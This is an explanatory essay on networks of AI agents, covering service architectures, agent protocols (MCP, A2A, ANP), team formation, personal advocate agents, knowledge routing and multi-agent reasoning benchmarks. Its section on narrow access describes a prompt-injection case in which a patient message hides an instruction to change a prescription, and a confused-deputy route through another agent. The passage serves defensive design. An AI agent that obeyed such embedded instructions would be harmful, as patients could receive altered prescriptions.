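Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied a similar division of labour to AI as a whole. He argued that a large collection of services could do the work of a single agent that could do almost anything and kept improving itself. Many people who worried about advanced AI at the time pictured such an agent. In Drexler's collection, one service might translate documents, another might design spacecraft, and others would coordinate them. Some would build new services, so the collection could keep taking on new kinds of task even if no single service was general.

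His argument for specialists starts with how knowledge divides. A chemical company needs experts in organic chemistry and in finance, but learning one subject hardly depends on learning the other, so different systems can learn them in parallel. The daily work divides in a similar way, and whoever coordinates it needs only a little of what each expert knows. A single system that did everything would have to reproduce these divisions internally, where they would be harder to see. Engineers can test separate services one at a time and use some to check others.

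Drexler also cites a translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised without anyone assigning them subjects. However, they were parts of one system and learned together, so the example supports specialisation inside a model at least as well as separate agents.

Language models have weakened the argument about learning. In 2019, Drexler could point out that recognising faces, playing Go and translating French took different networks, and he expected diminishing returns from extending one system to cover all human knowledge. One model can now translate, write code and discuss chemistry. His proposal holds up better than his examples because he never assumed that a narrow job required narrow knowledge. A good translator, for instance, has to know something about law and geology. The clinic's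 four agents fit his description, since they run on the same broad model but each has a limited job.

To match tasks with services, Drexler suggests embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or other object. If similar tasks and services have similar numbers, the network can search for the service closest to a given task. Such searches were already fast in 2019. He cites an algorithm that finds the 100 closest matches among more than ten million in a few milliseconds. If no service is close enough, another service, which is slower and uses more resources, would build one.

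### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of this kind. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Each agent would lack some of the necessary skills or tools but could pass work to others that had them. In their example, a coordinator has to produce a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then writes the summary.

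A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could also write that report, so the example supports using separate agents only if there is some reason to keep the tools apart. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that agents can't yet complete long tasks, since most models had time horizons below three hours on software work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That figure is out of date. METR, which runs these measurements, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026.

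The paper's economic argument for specialists applies even if agents are highly capable. Using the best model for every task is too expensive, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. Developers also build software around models to suit one field, which can improve their work there and worsen it elsewhere. If customers keep paying for specialists, much of the progress will come from better ways of sending each task to the right one. A new coordinator could then suddenly make a whole network more capable, perhaps without anyone noticing at first. The paper therefore proposes safeguards for networks as well as for individual agents.

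Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising groups. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member could. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect AI to develop similarly and compare its growth to that of a city, with people and agents in many roles. A court works because the judge, the attorneys and the jury have defined duties, whoever fills those roles. In a network of agents, it would likewise matter less which model did a job than whether it followed the rules of its role.

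They also point to their own research on reasoning models, whose reasoning seems to include debates between different perspectives. That is at least as good an argument for a single model, because the debate happens without a network. The history is also an uncertain guide, because an agent can copy itself, whereas a scribe could not pass his memory to a colleague.

The arguments for specialists based on skill are weaker than they looked in 2019 or even 2025, and the argument based on price depends on how prices change. The clinic's agents are equally skilled and cost the same to run, but they differ in what they are allowed to open. The protocols now in use let them work together without changing those permissions.

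### One request through today's protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Suppose a doctor asks the doctors' agent whether the patient can start her treatment on Tuesday.

The agent first checks the calendar through an MCP server, a small program the clinic runs between the calendar and any agent that uses it. The agent's software requests a list of the server's tools and receives their names, descriptions and required inputs. The model chooses the tool for finding free time and fills in the doctor's name and the date. The server checks that the agent has permission, searches the calendar and reports that the doctor is free after two, without having to reveal what the doctor is doing before then.

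The doctors' agent next asks the records agent which dose the patient needs, and the records agent replies that it is the reduced one. To find out whether the pharmacy has that dose, the doctors' agent downloads the pharmacy agent's card. In A2A, an agent card is a short file that gives an agent's name, address and skills, and the type of credentials it accepts. The doctors' agent already has credentials from the clinic's login system, and it attaches them to a message asking whether the reduced dose will be available on Tuesday afternoon.

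The pharmacy agent checks the credentials and decides whether this caller may ask about stock. It then opens a task with a unique identification number and reports that the task is in progress. If the message had left out the dose, the task's status would have changed to "input required" until the doctors' agent supplied it. The pharmacy agent could send updates during a longer job, but here it only has to query the stock database through its own MCP server. It replies that the reduced dose is in stock and marks the task as completed.

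The doctors' agent has not seen the stock database or the pharmacy agent's instructions and reasoning, and it doesn't need to be told which model the pharmacy agent runs on. The pharmacy agent has not been told who the patient is, because the message didn't name her. A2A does not enforce this, so the doctors' agent was responsible for leaving her name out.

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and Google announced A2A the following year. Both are now projects of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. MCP belongs to its Agentic AI Foundation, and Granados (2026), on that foundation's website, gave the latest version's date as 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the core of that version as stateless, so a server no longer has to keep a record of its earlier exchanges with an agent. Each request has to contain what the server needs to handle it, so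 any of a company's machines can answer. GitHub (2026), the site where many programmers keep their code, supported the new version before its official release, which shows that at least one large company takes the protocol seriously but is little evidence of how many others do.

Inside a clinic, one login system can verify every agent, but agents that belong to strangers may not share one. For these agents, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a peer-to-peer protocol (ANP) in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*. Each agent has an identifier that links to a public document containing a cryptographic key. The agent signs its requests with a matching private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key, so the two don't need accounts with the same company.

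ANP also lets agents agree on a format for their messages. One agent describes what it needs in ordinary language and proposes a format, which the other can accept, reject or replace with its own. Once they agree, each writes code to handle the format and they test it together. Chang and colleagues admit that this is slow and expensive, so they want agents to save and share the formats they settle on. For risky actions such as transferring money or disclosing private information, a person must approve the request before the agent signs it with a separate key. Chang and colleagues present ANP as a design and acknowledge that its success depends on developers adopting it.

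### Choosing a team

The protocols let agents work together but don't settle which ones should. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Internet of Agentic AI*, give a mathematical model of that choice. Each agent *a* has a set of capabilities *C*(*a*), and each task states how many agents it needs with each capability. A team covers the task if it includes the institution that started it and if, for every required capability *c*,

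number of agents in the team with *c* in *C*(*a*) ≥ *r*(*c*)

where *r*(*c*) is the number the task requires. The clinic's question requires one agent that can read the kidney test, one that can check the stock, one that can see the doctor's calendar and one that can ask the patient about other medicines. If each capability belongs to only one agent, the team has to include all four.

A team's total effort must also be no greater than the reward for completing the task. Among the teams that cover the task and meet this limit, the best in the model is the one that needs the least effort. Suppose the work of each of the clinic's agents takes 1 unit of effort, and each member of a team spends another 0.2 units communicating with each of the others. Suppose also that a nearby hospital has an agent that can access both the patient's records and a stock of the drug, and that its work takes 1.8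 units.

| Team | Covers the task? | Work | Communication | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors', records and pharmacy agents | No, nobody can ask the patient | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| All four clinic agents | Yes | 4.0 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Doctors', patients' and hospital agents | Yes | 3.8 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

If the answer is worth 6 units to the clinic, only the team with the hospital agent qualifies. The cheapest team would miss the painkiller, and the model rules it out only because someone included other medicines in the list of requirements. If the doctors' agent had left them out, that team would have counted as complete. Yang and Zhu take the list as given, but writing it may be the hardest part of the clinic's problem.

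One test of the model used a simulated network of 40 nodes, each with a random set of medical capabilities. The task needed five capabilities: reading forms, interpreting scans, making a diagnosis, checking insurance and talking to the patient. Even a network this small has about 550 billion possible teams that include the starting node, so the algorithm searches nearby nodes first and looks further only if it has to. In one example, it found a team of three nodes within two links of the start, with a cost of 4.51 and a reward of 8.25, in arbitrary units.

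When Yang and Zhu gave each agent more capabilities, the teams became smaller and closer together. This counts against specialists, because it means that broad agents need less communication. The hospital agent has the same advantage in the table. But the model includes no penalty for letting one agent open more systems.

### Why access stays narrow

Least privilege is a rule in security engineering that people and programs should have only the permissions their work requires. Chang and colleagues include it in ANP, where no agent trusts another by default and each request receives only the permissions needed for its task.

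The patients' agent has to read whatever patients send, and a message might contain a hidden instruction to change a prescription. Language models sometimes obey such instructions, because the text they should follow and the text they should only read arrive in the same context. If one agent did all the clinic's work, a single message could alter a prescription, but an agent that can open only its own conversations cannot alter one directly.

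Separate access limits how many systems one failure can expose, and it keeps the permission to read strangers' messages apart from the permission to change prescriptions. It doesn't necessarily make failures rarer. Suppose any agent goes badly wrong once in 1,000 requests. If a question goes to four agents, each with access to one system, there are about four chances in 1,000 of a failure that exposes one system. If it goes to a single agent with access to all four systems, there is one chance in 1,000 of a failure that exposes them all. On average, both arrangements expose 0.004 systems per question.

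These limits also work without anyone understanding what happens inside the model. Drexler lists several, including restrictions on what information a system receives and what it keeps from one job to the next. I think this is the strongest argument for specialists, because better models don't weaken it. A more capable agent could do more harm with the password to the patient files.

The patients' agent can't change a prescription itself, but it could still ask the records agent to do so. If the records agent carries out requests from any agent with valid credentials, the attacker needs only one more message. Programmers call this the confused deputy problem. The protection from narrow access therefore depends on the records agent checking who originally made the request and whether that person may change prescriptions, even when the request has passed through several other agents.

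### Connection costs and gatekeepers

The obvious objection to using so many specialists is that connecting them takes too much work. If 40 agents each need to use 25 systems, programmers might have to write 1,000 separate connections. With a common protocol, they would only have to add support for it once to each agent and each system, or 65 times in all. Tomašev and colleagues expect the amount of work each connection takes to determine how quickly networks grow. Networks will remain sparse if connections still take a lot of work, but they could grow faster than the means of keeping them safe if standards remove almost all of it.

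Messages in a shared format can still be misinterpreted. If the records system gives doses per day and the pharmacy gives them per tablet, a correctly formatted message could lead to the wrong amount. Smith warned in 1980 that his protocol specified which kinds of information a message should contain but left the user the harder job of supplying the content. ANP tries to help with shared vocabularies for describing agents and their services, but people would still have to agree on medical terms. A single agent that read both systems would face the same mismatch, though.

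A more political objection is that someone will control the directory. Smith's computers did not need one because a manager could announce a task to the whole network. With a million agents, each announcement would mean a million messages to process. Large networks will therefore need directories, and whoever runs the most popular one could charge for listings or hide competitors.

ANP lets each website publish a list of its agents at a standard address. Anyone who knows the clinic's web address can find its agents without a directory. People who don't know it can use a search service where agents register. The descriptions stay on the agents' own websites, so rival search services can index them too, and an agent that one service excludes may still appear in another. That won't help much if nearly everyone uses the same service, and most people may never bother to try another. Today's internet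 also runs on open protocols, yet Chang and colleagues complain that a few large platforms dominate it.

### A million agents

If this view is right, no agent in a network of a million would have most of the information the others had. For a typical task, a handful of agents would find each other through a search, work together briefly and then separate. Tomašev and colleagues think some groups might settle into permanent clusters that exchange a lot of information. Coordinators would have information about what each agent could do, but couldn't open the systems themselves.

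People would also be part of the network. Evans and colleagues imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. Some agents would monitor others. For example, a labour department's agent might check whether a company's hiring system discriminates. Yang and Zhu simulated only 40 nodes, and their search through possible teams would need drastic shortcuts to work on networks as large as those Evans and colleagues predict.

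Growth would also serve a different purpose than in Patel's firm, where the millionth copy would mostly add labour. In a network of specialists, the millionth agent could be very valuable if only it were allowed to open a particular hospital's records. It would add little if a thousand others could already open them, and its credentials would still need protecting.

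## The case for an agent for each person or group

An agent with access to a database can get from it only what somebody has recorded. The clinic's painkiller was not in any database, and the patient might not have mentioned it even to her own agent if she had expected her doctor to read the conversation. Some people therefore want each person or group to have its own agent, in a network that connects these agents without merging their information.

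### An agent that works for one side

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, offers the most ambitious version of this view. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that a central planner can't have the detailed knowledge people have of their own circumstances. Someone may put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or share a car only if it adds less than ten minutes to the journey. A personal agent could learn many such preferences over years of conversation.

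It could then use them in negotiations that nobody would bother to hold today. Ronald Coase, whose account of firms Patel used, also argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma charges delivery trucks a fee to enter the family's street. Each truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option.

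Giving each person or group an agent only works if the agent is loyal. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. They see today's large online platforms as go-betweens that serve themselves, and they fear that an agent run by such a company would use its close knowledge of its users against them. They want agents that run on the user's own device or a private server and act only for that user. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that better models won't solve the problem, because a company that profits from holding people's attention will use a better model to hold it longer.

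The same reasoning applies to a single agent that reads everything in the clinic. However capable it was, it would have to decide whether to go against the patient's wishes and tell the doctor about the painkiller. Giving each side its own agent doesn't end the conflict, but it makes clear which side each agent represents.

### Who knows what

A group can work well even if none of its members knows everything, provided they know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this a transactive memory system in 1987. A nurse doesn't have to remember every drug interaction if she knows which colleague does. Besides this directory of who knows what, Sundaresan lists two other parts: a way of sending new knowledge to the person who should hold it, and a sense of how far to trust each expert. (Kim and colleagues borrowed Wegner's term for their store of agents' records, but their agents search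 the store instead of asking each other.)

When people maintain the directory, it needs constant upkeep. Busy employees stop updating it, it goes out of date, and eventually the others stop using it. An agent that is present while someone works could update it without any extra effort from that person.

### How Hivemind finds a colleague's answer

Hivemind, the proposal in which Alice's assistant finds Bob's old solution to a login problem, is meant to automate the directory. As Bob solves the problem during his ordinary work, his assistant records his decisions and the reasons for them in its memory, on his own system.

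Before Alice's assistant can request any of this, Alice and Bob must both agree to connect, and each picks the subjects to share. A central server gives each assistant a signed token that lists the subjects it may request information about. Bob can cancel Alice's token at any time, and within seconds his software will start refusing her assistant's requests.

The assistants next build the directory. Bob's software sends his notes on the shared subjects, encrypted, to Alice's just once, and a language model there reduces them to eight to twelve short topic descriptions. Every day after that, the two assistants exchange the names of their subjects, with four or five alternative names for each, because teams often use different words for the same thing.

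When Alice needs help, her assistant turns her question into an embedding and sends it with the token through the server, which can't read it. Bob's software searches his notes, removes anything he has marked as private, and sends back the rest under his name. If he has nothing useful but one of his contacts might, Alice gets a pointer to that person instead.

The indexing step fits badly with the promise that knowledge stays with its owner, since Bob's shared notes leave his machine as soon as he connects to Alice. Sundaresan admits that nothing stops Alice from copying what she receives. Bob's real protection is choosing at the start which subjects to share. The server can't read the notes, but it can see who contacts whom and which subjects they share.

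Sundaresan built a prototype and ran nine scripted scenarios on one machine, with invented memories for Alice, Bob and a third colleague, Carol. All nine passed. In one, the prototype found the answer to a question about a "pharmaceutical compound registry" in notes that Bob had filed under "drug-discovery". The scenarios show that the software follows the design, but they included no real users and no comparison with a rival system, so it is still unknown whether Hivemind would help a company.

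A central store would be simpler, and it would still have the answer when Bob's laptop was off. But people may share less when their employer can see and search every contribution. The evidence is mixed. In a study of military officers, close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing, but another study found more sharing where monitoring was meant to help employees develop. Sundaresan therefore calls the idea a hypothesis.

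### One week with three biologists

Hivemind can help Alice only after she asks. Mycelium, a system built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, also sends people findings they haven't asked for. Each researcher works with a separate chatbot, and the system records their observations, hypotheses and open questions in a shared graph that links every claim to its evidence. The graph makes Mycelium less private than Hivemind, but the researchers keep separate conversations and can go on disagreeing.

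Choudhury, Czajka and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Intelligence*, give a formula for deciding whether one person's finding should reach another. Let *H* be what the receiver currently believes, and *V*(*H*) the expected value of the best action open to them given those beliefs. The value of sending them a finding *v* is

Δ = *V*(*H* updated with *v*) − *V*(*H*)

and the system should send it if Δ is above a chosen threshold.

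The clinic example shows a problem with this formula. Suppose the doctors' agent can book treatment for Tuesday or Thursday. Tuesday is worth 10 if treatment is safe and −90 if the painkiller is still in the patient's body. Thursday is safe either way but worth only 6. The agent estimates a 2% chance that the patient took the painkiller too recently, so Tuesday's expected value is 8 and the agent books it. But the patients' agent has the date of the last dose.

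| Last dose | Best choice once the doctors' agent has the date | Δ | Gain from changing the booking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturday | Tuesday, worth 10 | +2 | 0 |
| Monday | Thursday, worth 6 | −2 | 96 |

A system that followed the formula literally would pass on the good news, which changes nothing, and hold back the warning, because bad news lowers the value of even the best choice. The last column fixes this by comparing the new choice with the old one after taking the news into account. The working system may not have this fault, because it scores whether a finding supports, refines or conflicts with someone's current analysis, so a warning can count as relevant.

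Three biologists used Mycelium for a week to study how a bacterium, *Pseudomonas putida*, accumulates a chemical called gluconate. One of them, an expert on gene regulation, noticed that the usual genes for taking up gluconate were not switching on. Mycelium sent this finding to a colleague, who had independently found that the matching proteins were missing from the strongest signals in her data. Both results had been puzzling, but together they suggested a different explanation. The third researcher's chemical measurements then shifted the protein work from ranking proteins to looking for testable mechanisms. By the end of the week, the team had a plan for experiments.

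Choudhury's team gave the same data to two single agents, which ran on the same model as Mycelium (Claude Opus 4.8) with a higher reasoning setting. All the runs together produced 26 useful claims and ideas. The biologists with Mycelium produced 25 of them, and the single agents produced 17 and 18. Of the biologists' items, 17 were specific enough for an experiment, compared with 9 and 11 from the single agents. One of the single agents produced the only item the biologists missed, a warning that the bacterium needs oxygen while the planned test platform is anaerobic.

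The biologists brought their own expertise and the single agents worked without any experts, so the comparison doesn't show how much Mycelium's routing contributed. Measuring that would require the same three people to do similar work with ordinary chatbots and email. All three also co-wrote the paper, and Choudhury and colleagues don't say who scored the results. They say the week replaced four to six months of exchanges between people, but no team did the slower version for comparison. A single deployment can show that a finding sent this way changed a colleague's analysis, but not how often that would happen elsewhere.

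They concede that one model with all the data could in principle find the same connections. They say a network is necessary when the evidence can't legally or physically go into one context, or when a team needs judgements that don't share the same errors. Every Mycelium agent ran on the same model, so most of the independence between judgements had to come from the people.

### When an agent has to ask around

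If knowledge stays with people, an agent has to ask for it, and can do worse as a result. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, tested four OpenAI models on 18 customer-service tasks. When the agent had all the shop's tools, average success was 83%. When it had to go through one helper who had them all, average success was 74%. It was 45% when six helpers had different tools, didn't announce which, and never suggested someone else if they couldn't answer.

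Hsu and Lu chose their main comparison, between one helper and six, before the experiment. GPT-5.2, the oldest model, lost 63 percentage points (95% interval 46 to 80), and GPT-5.4 lost 30 (16 to 43). GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each lost 11, but both intervals included no loss. With six helpers, a task cost $1.06 on average, more than twice as much as under either of the other arrangements.

A directory would have solved only part of the problem. Every model contacted at least 62% of the helpers it needed, but GPT-5.2 got only 27% of them to take the required action, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 72 of the 118 failures with six helpers, the agent approached the right helper and still didn't get the information.

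GPT-5.5 played all the helpers, though, so it may have caused some of those failures. The six-helper arrangement also changed several things at once, and its ban on referrals removed what a transactive memory provides. All 18 tasks came from one field, and the researchers had to repair and rerun eight of them after the first batch of runs.

Hsu and Lu also report that the six-helper arrangement separated five of the six pairs of models, while the centralised ones separated none. They noticed this only after seeing the results. In a stricter test, three of the six gaps had widened, all of them involving GPT-5.2. When they split the tasks into random halves, the ranking of the models was not clearly more consistent than chance. The experiment is good evidence that having to consult several helpers hurt the two older models, but it doesn't show how much this would slow the best current ones.

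### Loyalty and hard bargaining

Sundaresan argues that agents have no ego, no fear of asking a senior colleague, and no incentive to withhold knowledge. The last point is true only if their users have no such incentive. If a user's expertise protects their job, an agent that serves them well may withhold it, and Sundaresan accepts that no technical system can overcome deliberate withholding.

Agents may also be poor guardians. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) ran 1,049 games in which one agent asked for something that another held. How often a model refused on the first turn predicted its total losses, even in other games. A patient's secrets might therefore depend on a habit of the model that she has never heard of. (Leaks between people are a large subject of their own.)

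Krier's proposal also needs agents that can find deals that suit both sides. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this well but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers strongly influenced the result, and making agents state what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the final agreements more efficient.

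Better negotiators would create a different problem, because a loyal agent may have a reason to lie. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could each privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine these into one offer. He thinks owners would do best to answer honestly, since everyone receives the same price. But suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $50,000, and the developer will pay up to $180,000 in total. If all three have to agree and they answer honestly, each receives $50,000. If the third owner instead claims a minimum of $60,000, each receives $60,000 and the deal still goes through. Krier also proposes a charge that rises with the price an owner demands, which would make such claims more expensive.

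### People with weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that negotiated for people over real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One employee received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

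Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one run counted. In two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. The average price was about $20, and for the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

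People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals about as fair as the others did (4.06 against 4.05, where 4 was perfectly fair). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were colleagues in a friendly market, and both models are now old, but other work also finds that weaker agents do worse. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports significant financial losses for consumers whose agents face stronger ones. In simulated supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models captured more of the possible gains and avoided bad contracts more reliably.

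Krier proposes that governments or charities provide everyone with a basic agent, much as courts provide public defenders. He expects the cost to fall quickly and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Kapoor and colleagues suggest letting people tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability. That would protect people with weak agents from being outplayed, but it might shut them out of much of the market. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that today's platforms already have enormous power over their users, and that personal agents could reduce it.

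A basic agent would help only if it kept up with the agents it faced, and competition may not ensure that. Krier expects people to identify and abandon agents that serve them badly, but in Project Deal people couldn't tell which agent had served them worse. Loyalty could be just as hard to judge. Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to guarantee loyalty, and that a company that starts out on the user's side may later change its business.

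### Hearing only one's own side

An agent that learns what someone likes could also learn what they would rather not hear. Kapoor and colleagues note that people worried about filter bubbles today can still combine several sources and come across some variety. An agent that does all of someone's browsing would control what reaches them and how it is presented. They raise this as a danger of agents run by platforms, but a loyal agent could also narrow what its user sees by giving them what they enjoy.

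The problem could be worse for groups. If a hospital's doctors and managers had separate agents, each agent might adopt its own group's account of a dispute, even if serving one group didn't change the agent permanently. Hivemind could reinforce this because people connect to colleagues they already trust. Mycelium offers a partial remedy because it can send someone a finding that contradicts their analysis. But its three users wanted to solve the same problem, so their experience is weak evidence of how people would react to unwelcome findings from a rival group.

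### A million representatives

In *The Agent Network*, van der Schaar proposes a network of millions of agents owned by individuals, companies and public bodies. Some would represent a whole corporation or a national health system. Shared infrastructure would help the agents find each other, negotiate, carry out work and settle disputes, but they and their owners would still make the decisions.

Agents might find each other without a central directory. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a peer-to-peer design in which an agent broadcasts a short summary of what its user needs, and other agents get in touch if they judge that they can help. Before working together, the agents check each other's identity and reputation. The network keeps a separate reputation for each topic so that an agent can't use a good record in one field to cheat in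 another. So far, the evidence consists of simulations and prototypes of separate parts.

Most of these agents would never deal with each other. If each of a million people trusted 150 others, the network would have 75 million links, compared with about 500 billion if everyone were connected to everyone. Through a single referral of the kind Hivemind uses, a person could still reach 22,350 more people, or fewer if their contacts overlapped.

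Krier also imagines agents forming coalitions. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could join together almost instantly and name a single price. Courts would still have to enforce the deal, and voters and lawmakers would have to decide whether the residents start with a right to clean air or the factory with a right to pollute, since that determines who pays whom.

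## Can models that hold different facts pool them?

If every person has their own agent, the network can't collect all the facts in advance, so it relies on each agent to bring up the right one when it matters. A network of specialists relies on this too, as do copies of one model when a fact belongs to a single case. Groups of people often fail to exchange even a few facts.

### The hidden profile

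In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied groups whose members together had all the facts they needed to choose well, though each member's own facts favoured a worse option. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

Suppose four agents must choose between treatments A and B, and all merits count equally. A has three merits, which all four agents know. B has four merits, and each agent knows a different one. Before any discussion, every agent would vote for A because it knows three merits of A and only one of B, even though B has more merits in total.

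Discussion doesn't help until it is nearly complete:

| Merits of B mentioned so far | Merits of B known to an agent that has spoken | Merits of B known to an agent that hasn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | – |

Since A has three merits, no agent prefers B until three of the four have shared their facts. At that point only the fourth agent prefers B, and the other three see a tie. All four prefer B only when every agent has shared its fact. If each agent has an 80% chance of sharing, all four will do so 41% of the time.

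Facts that every agent knows are also more likely to come up by chance. Suppose each agent has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact it knows. A merit of A that all four agents know then has an 87% chance of coming up, while a merit of B that only one agent knows has a 40% chance.

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 25 years of such experiments on people. As Babu and colleagues summarise, the groups talked far more about facts everyone had than about facts only one member had. They were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

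### HiddenBench

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave language models the same kind of problem. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks, nearly all for four agents and the rest for three.

In one task, four agents have to choose where to evacuate a town. The facts they all share make West City, reached by a bridge, and East Town, reached by a tunnel, look better than North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a large fire has blocked the truck. No single fact rules out a route, so an agent can easily think its own fact unimportant. But the first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel,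 which leaves only North Hill.

Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. Li and colleagues tested both people and GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks. People chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion, 38.5% after it, and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 scored 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3% in the same conditions. GPT-4.1 used the full information better than people did, but was worse at recovering it through conversation.

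Li and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to generate 200 candidate tasks for the benchmark, and kept 57 that it could usually solve with all the facts but rarely without them. They added five tasks from earlier studies of people and three of their own, then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Average accuracy after discussion was 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

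The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, 31 percentage points below its score with full information. GPT-5-nano did no better after discussion than before. Models that did well on their own didn't reliably do well in a group.

These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary network would fail, because the shared facts in every task point to a wrong answer, while in everyday work they often point to the right one. The models are also old, but newer ones still have the problem. When Babu and colleagues ran the tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, it scored 43% when the agents simply took turns and 95% when they all had the full information.

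### Not telling and not asking

A group can fail because an agent doesn't mention what it knows, because nobody asks, or because the agents can't work out the answer from what they have heard. To separate the last cause from the other two, Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in its first message. They also tried a "secretary" that summarised the discussion after each round, and a short two-stage procedure. In each of two rounds, every agent gives one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarise the best evidence and what remains uncertain, and vote. The table shows accuracy on 18 of the tasks.

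| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion with a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| State every fact in the first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

On these tasks, the agents could nearly always combine the facts once they had them. The size of the gains is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the whole benchmark with free discussion, so these 18 tasks seem to have been unusually hard for it.

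Telling GPT-4.1 agents that they held different information raised accuracy on the three original tasks from 23% to 37%. Instructing them to share everything raised it to 47%. Giving them more time did not help, since accuracy was 23% after 15 rounds and 13% after 20. Small differences between these figures mean little because there were only three tasks.

A dissenting agent could raise or lower accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23% to 49%. The same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%, perhaps because its agents were already sharing information well and the arguing disrupted this.

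Larger groups did worse overall. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. This is consistent with how hidden-profile tasks work. If the answer needs a fact from every agent, and each agent mentions its fact 80% of the time, all the facts come out in a group of seven only 21% of the time. But groups of six did better than groups of five, and there were only five tasks at each of the larger sizes.

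Making every agent state everything it knows fixes both the failure to share facts and the failure to ask for them, so it can't show which caused the problem. Li and colleagues' transcripts suggest that both matter. Agents in the better groups remarked when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew, while those in weaker groups agreed on a town before sharing their private facts. Hsu and Lu's customer-service tests are clearer evidence of a failure to share, since agents there often asked the right helper but didn't get the information.

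The clinic could fail in either way. The patients' agent may not mention the painkiller if nobody has told it that a treatment is planned. The doctors' agent may not ask about painkillers if it has no reason to suspect that the patient takes any. It would be enough for the doctors' agent to ask a general question, such as whether she has mentioned anything that could affect treatment on Tuesday.

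### Not combining

HiddenBench's answers follow quickly from a handful of facts, but *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested problems that also require calculation. A program generates random data, divides it into equal parts and gives one part to each agent. To find the largest number overall, for example, the agents have to compare the largest number in each part. The instructions explain the task and give some guidance on its structure, but the agents decide what to send and to whom.

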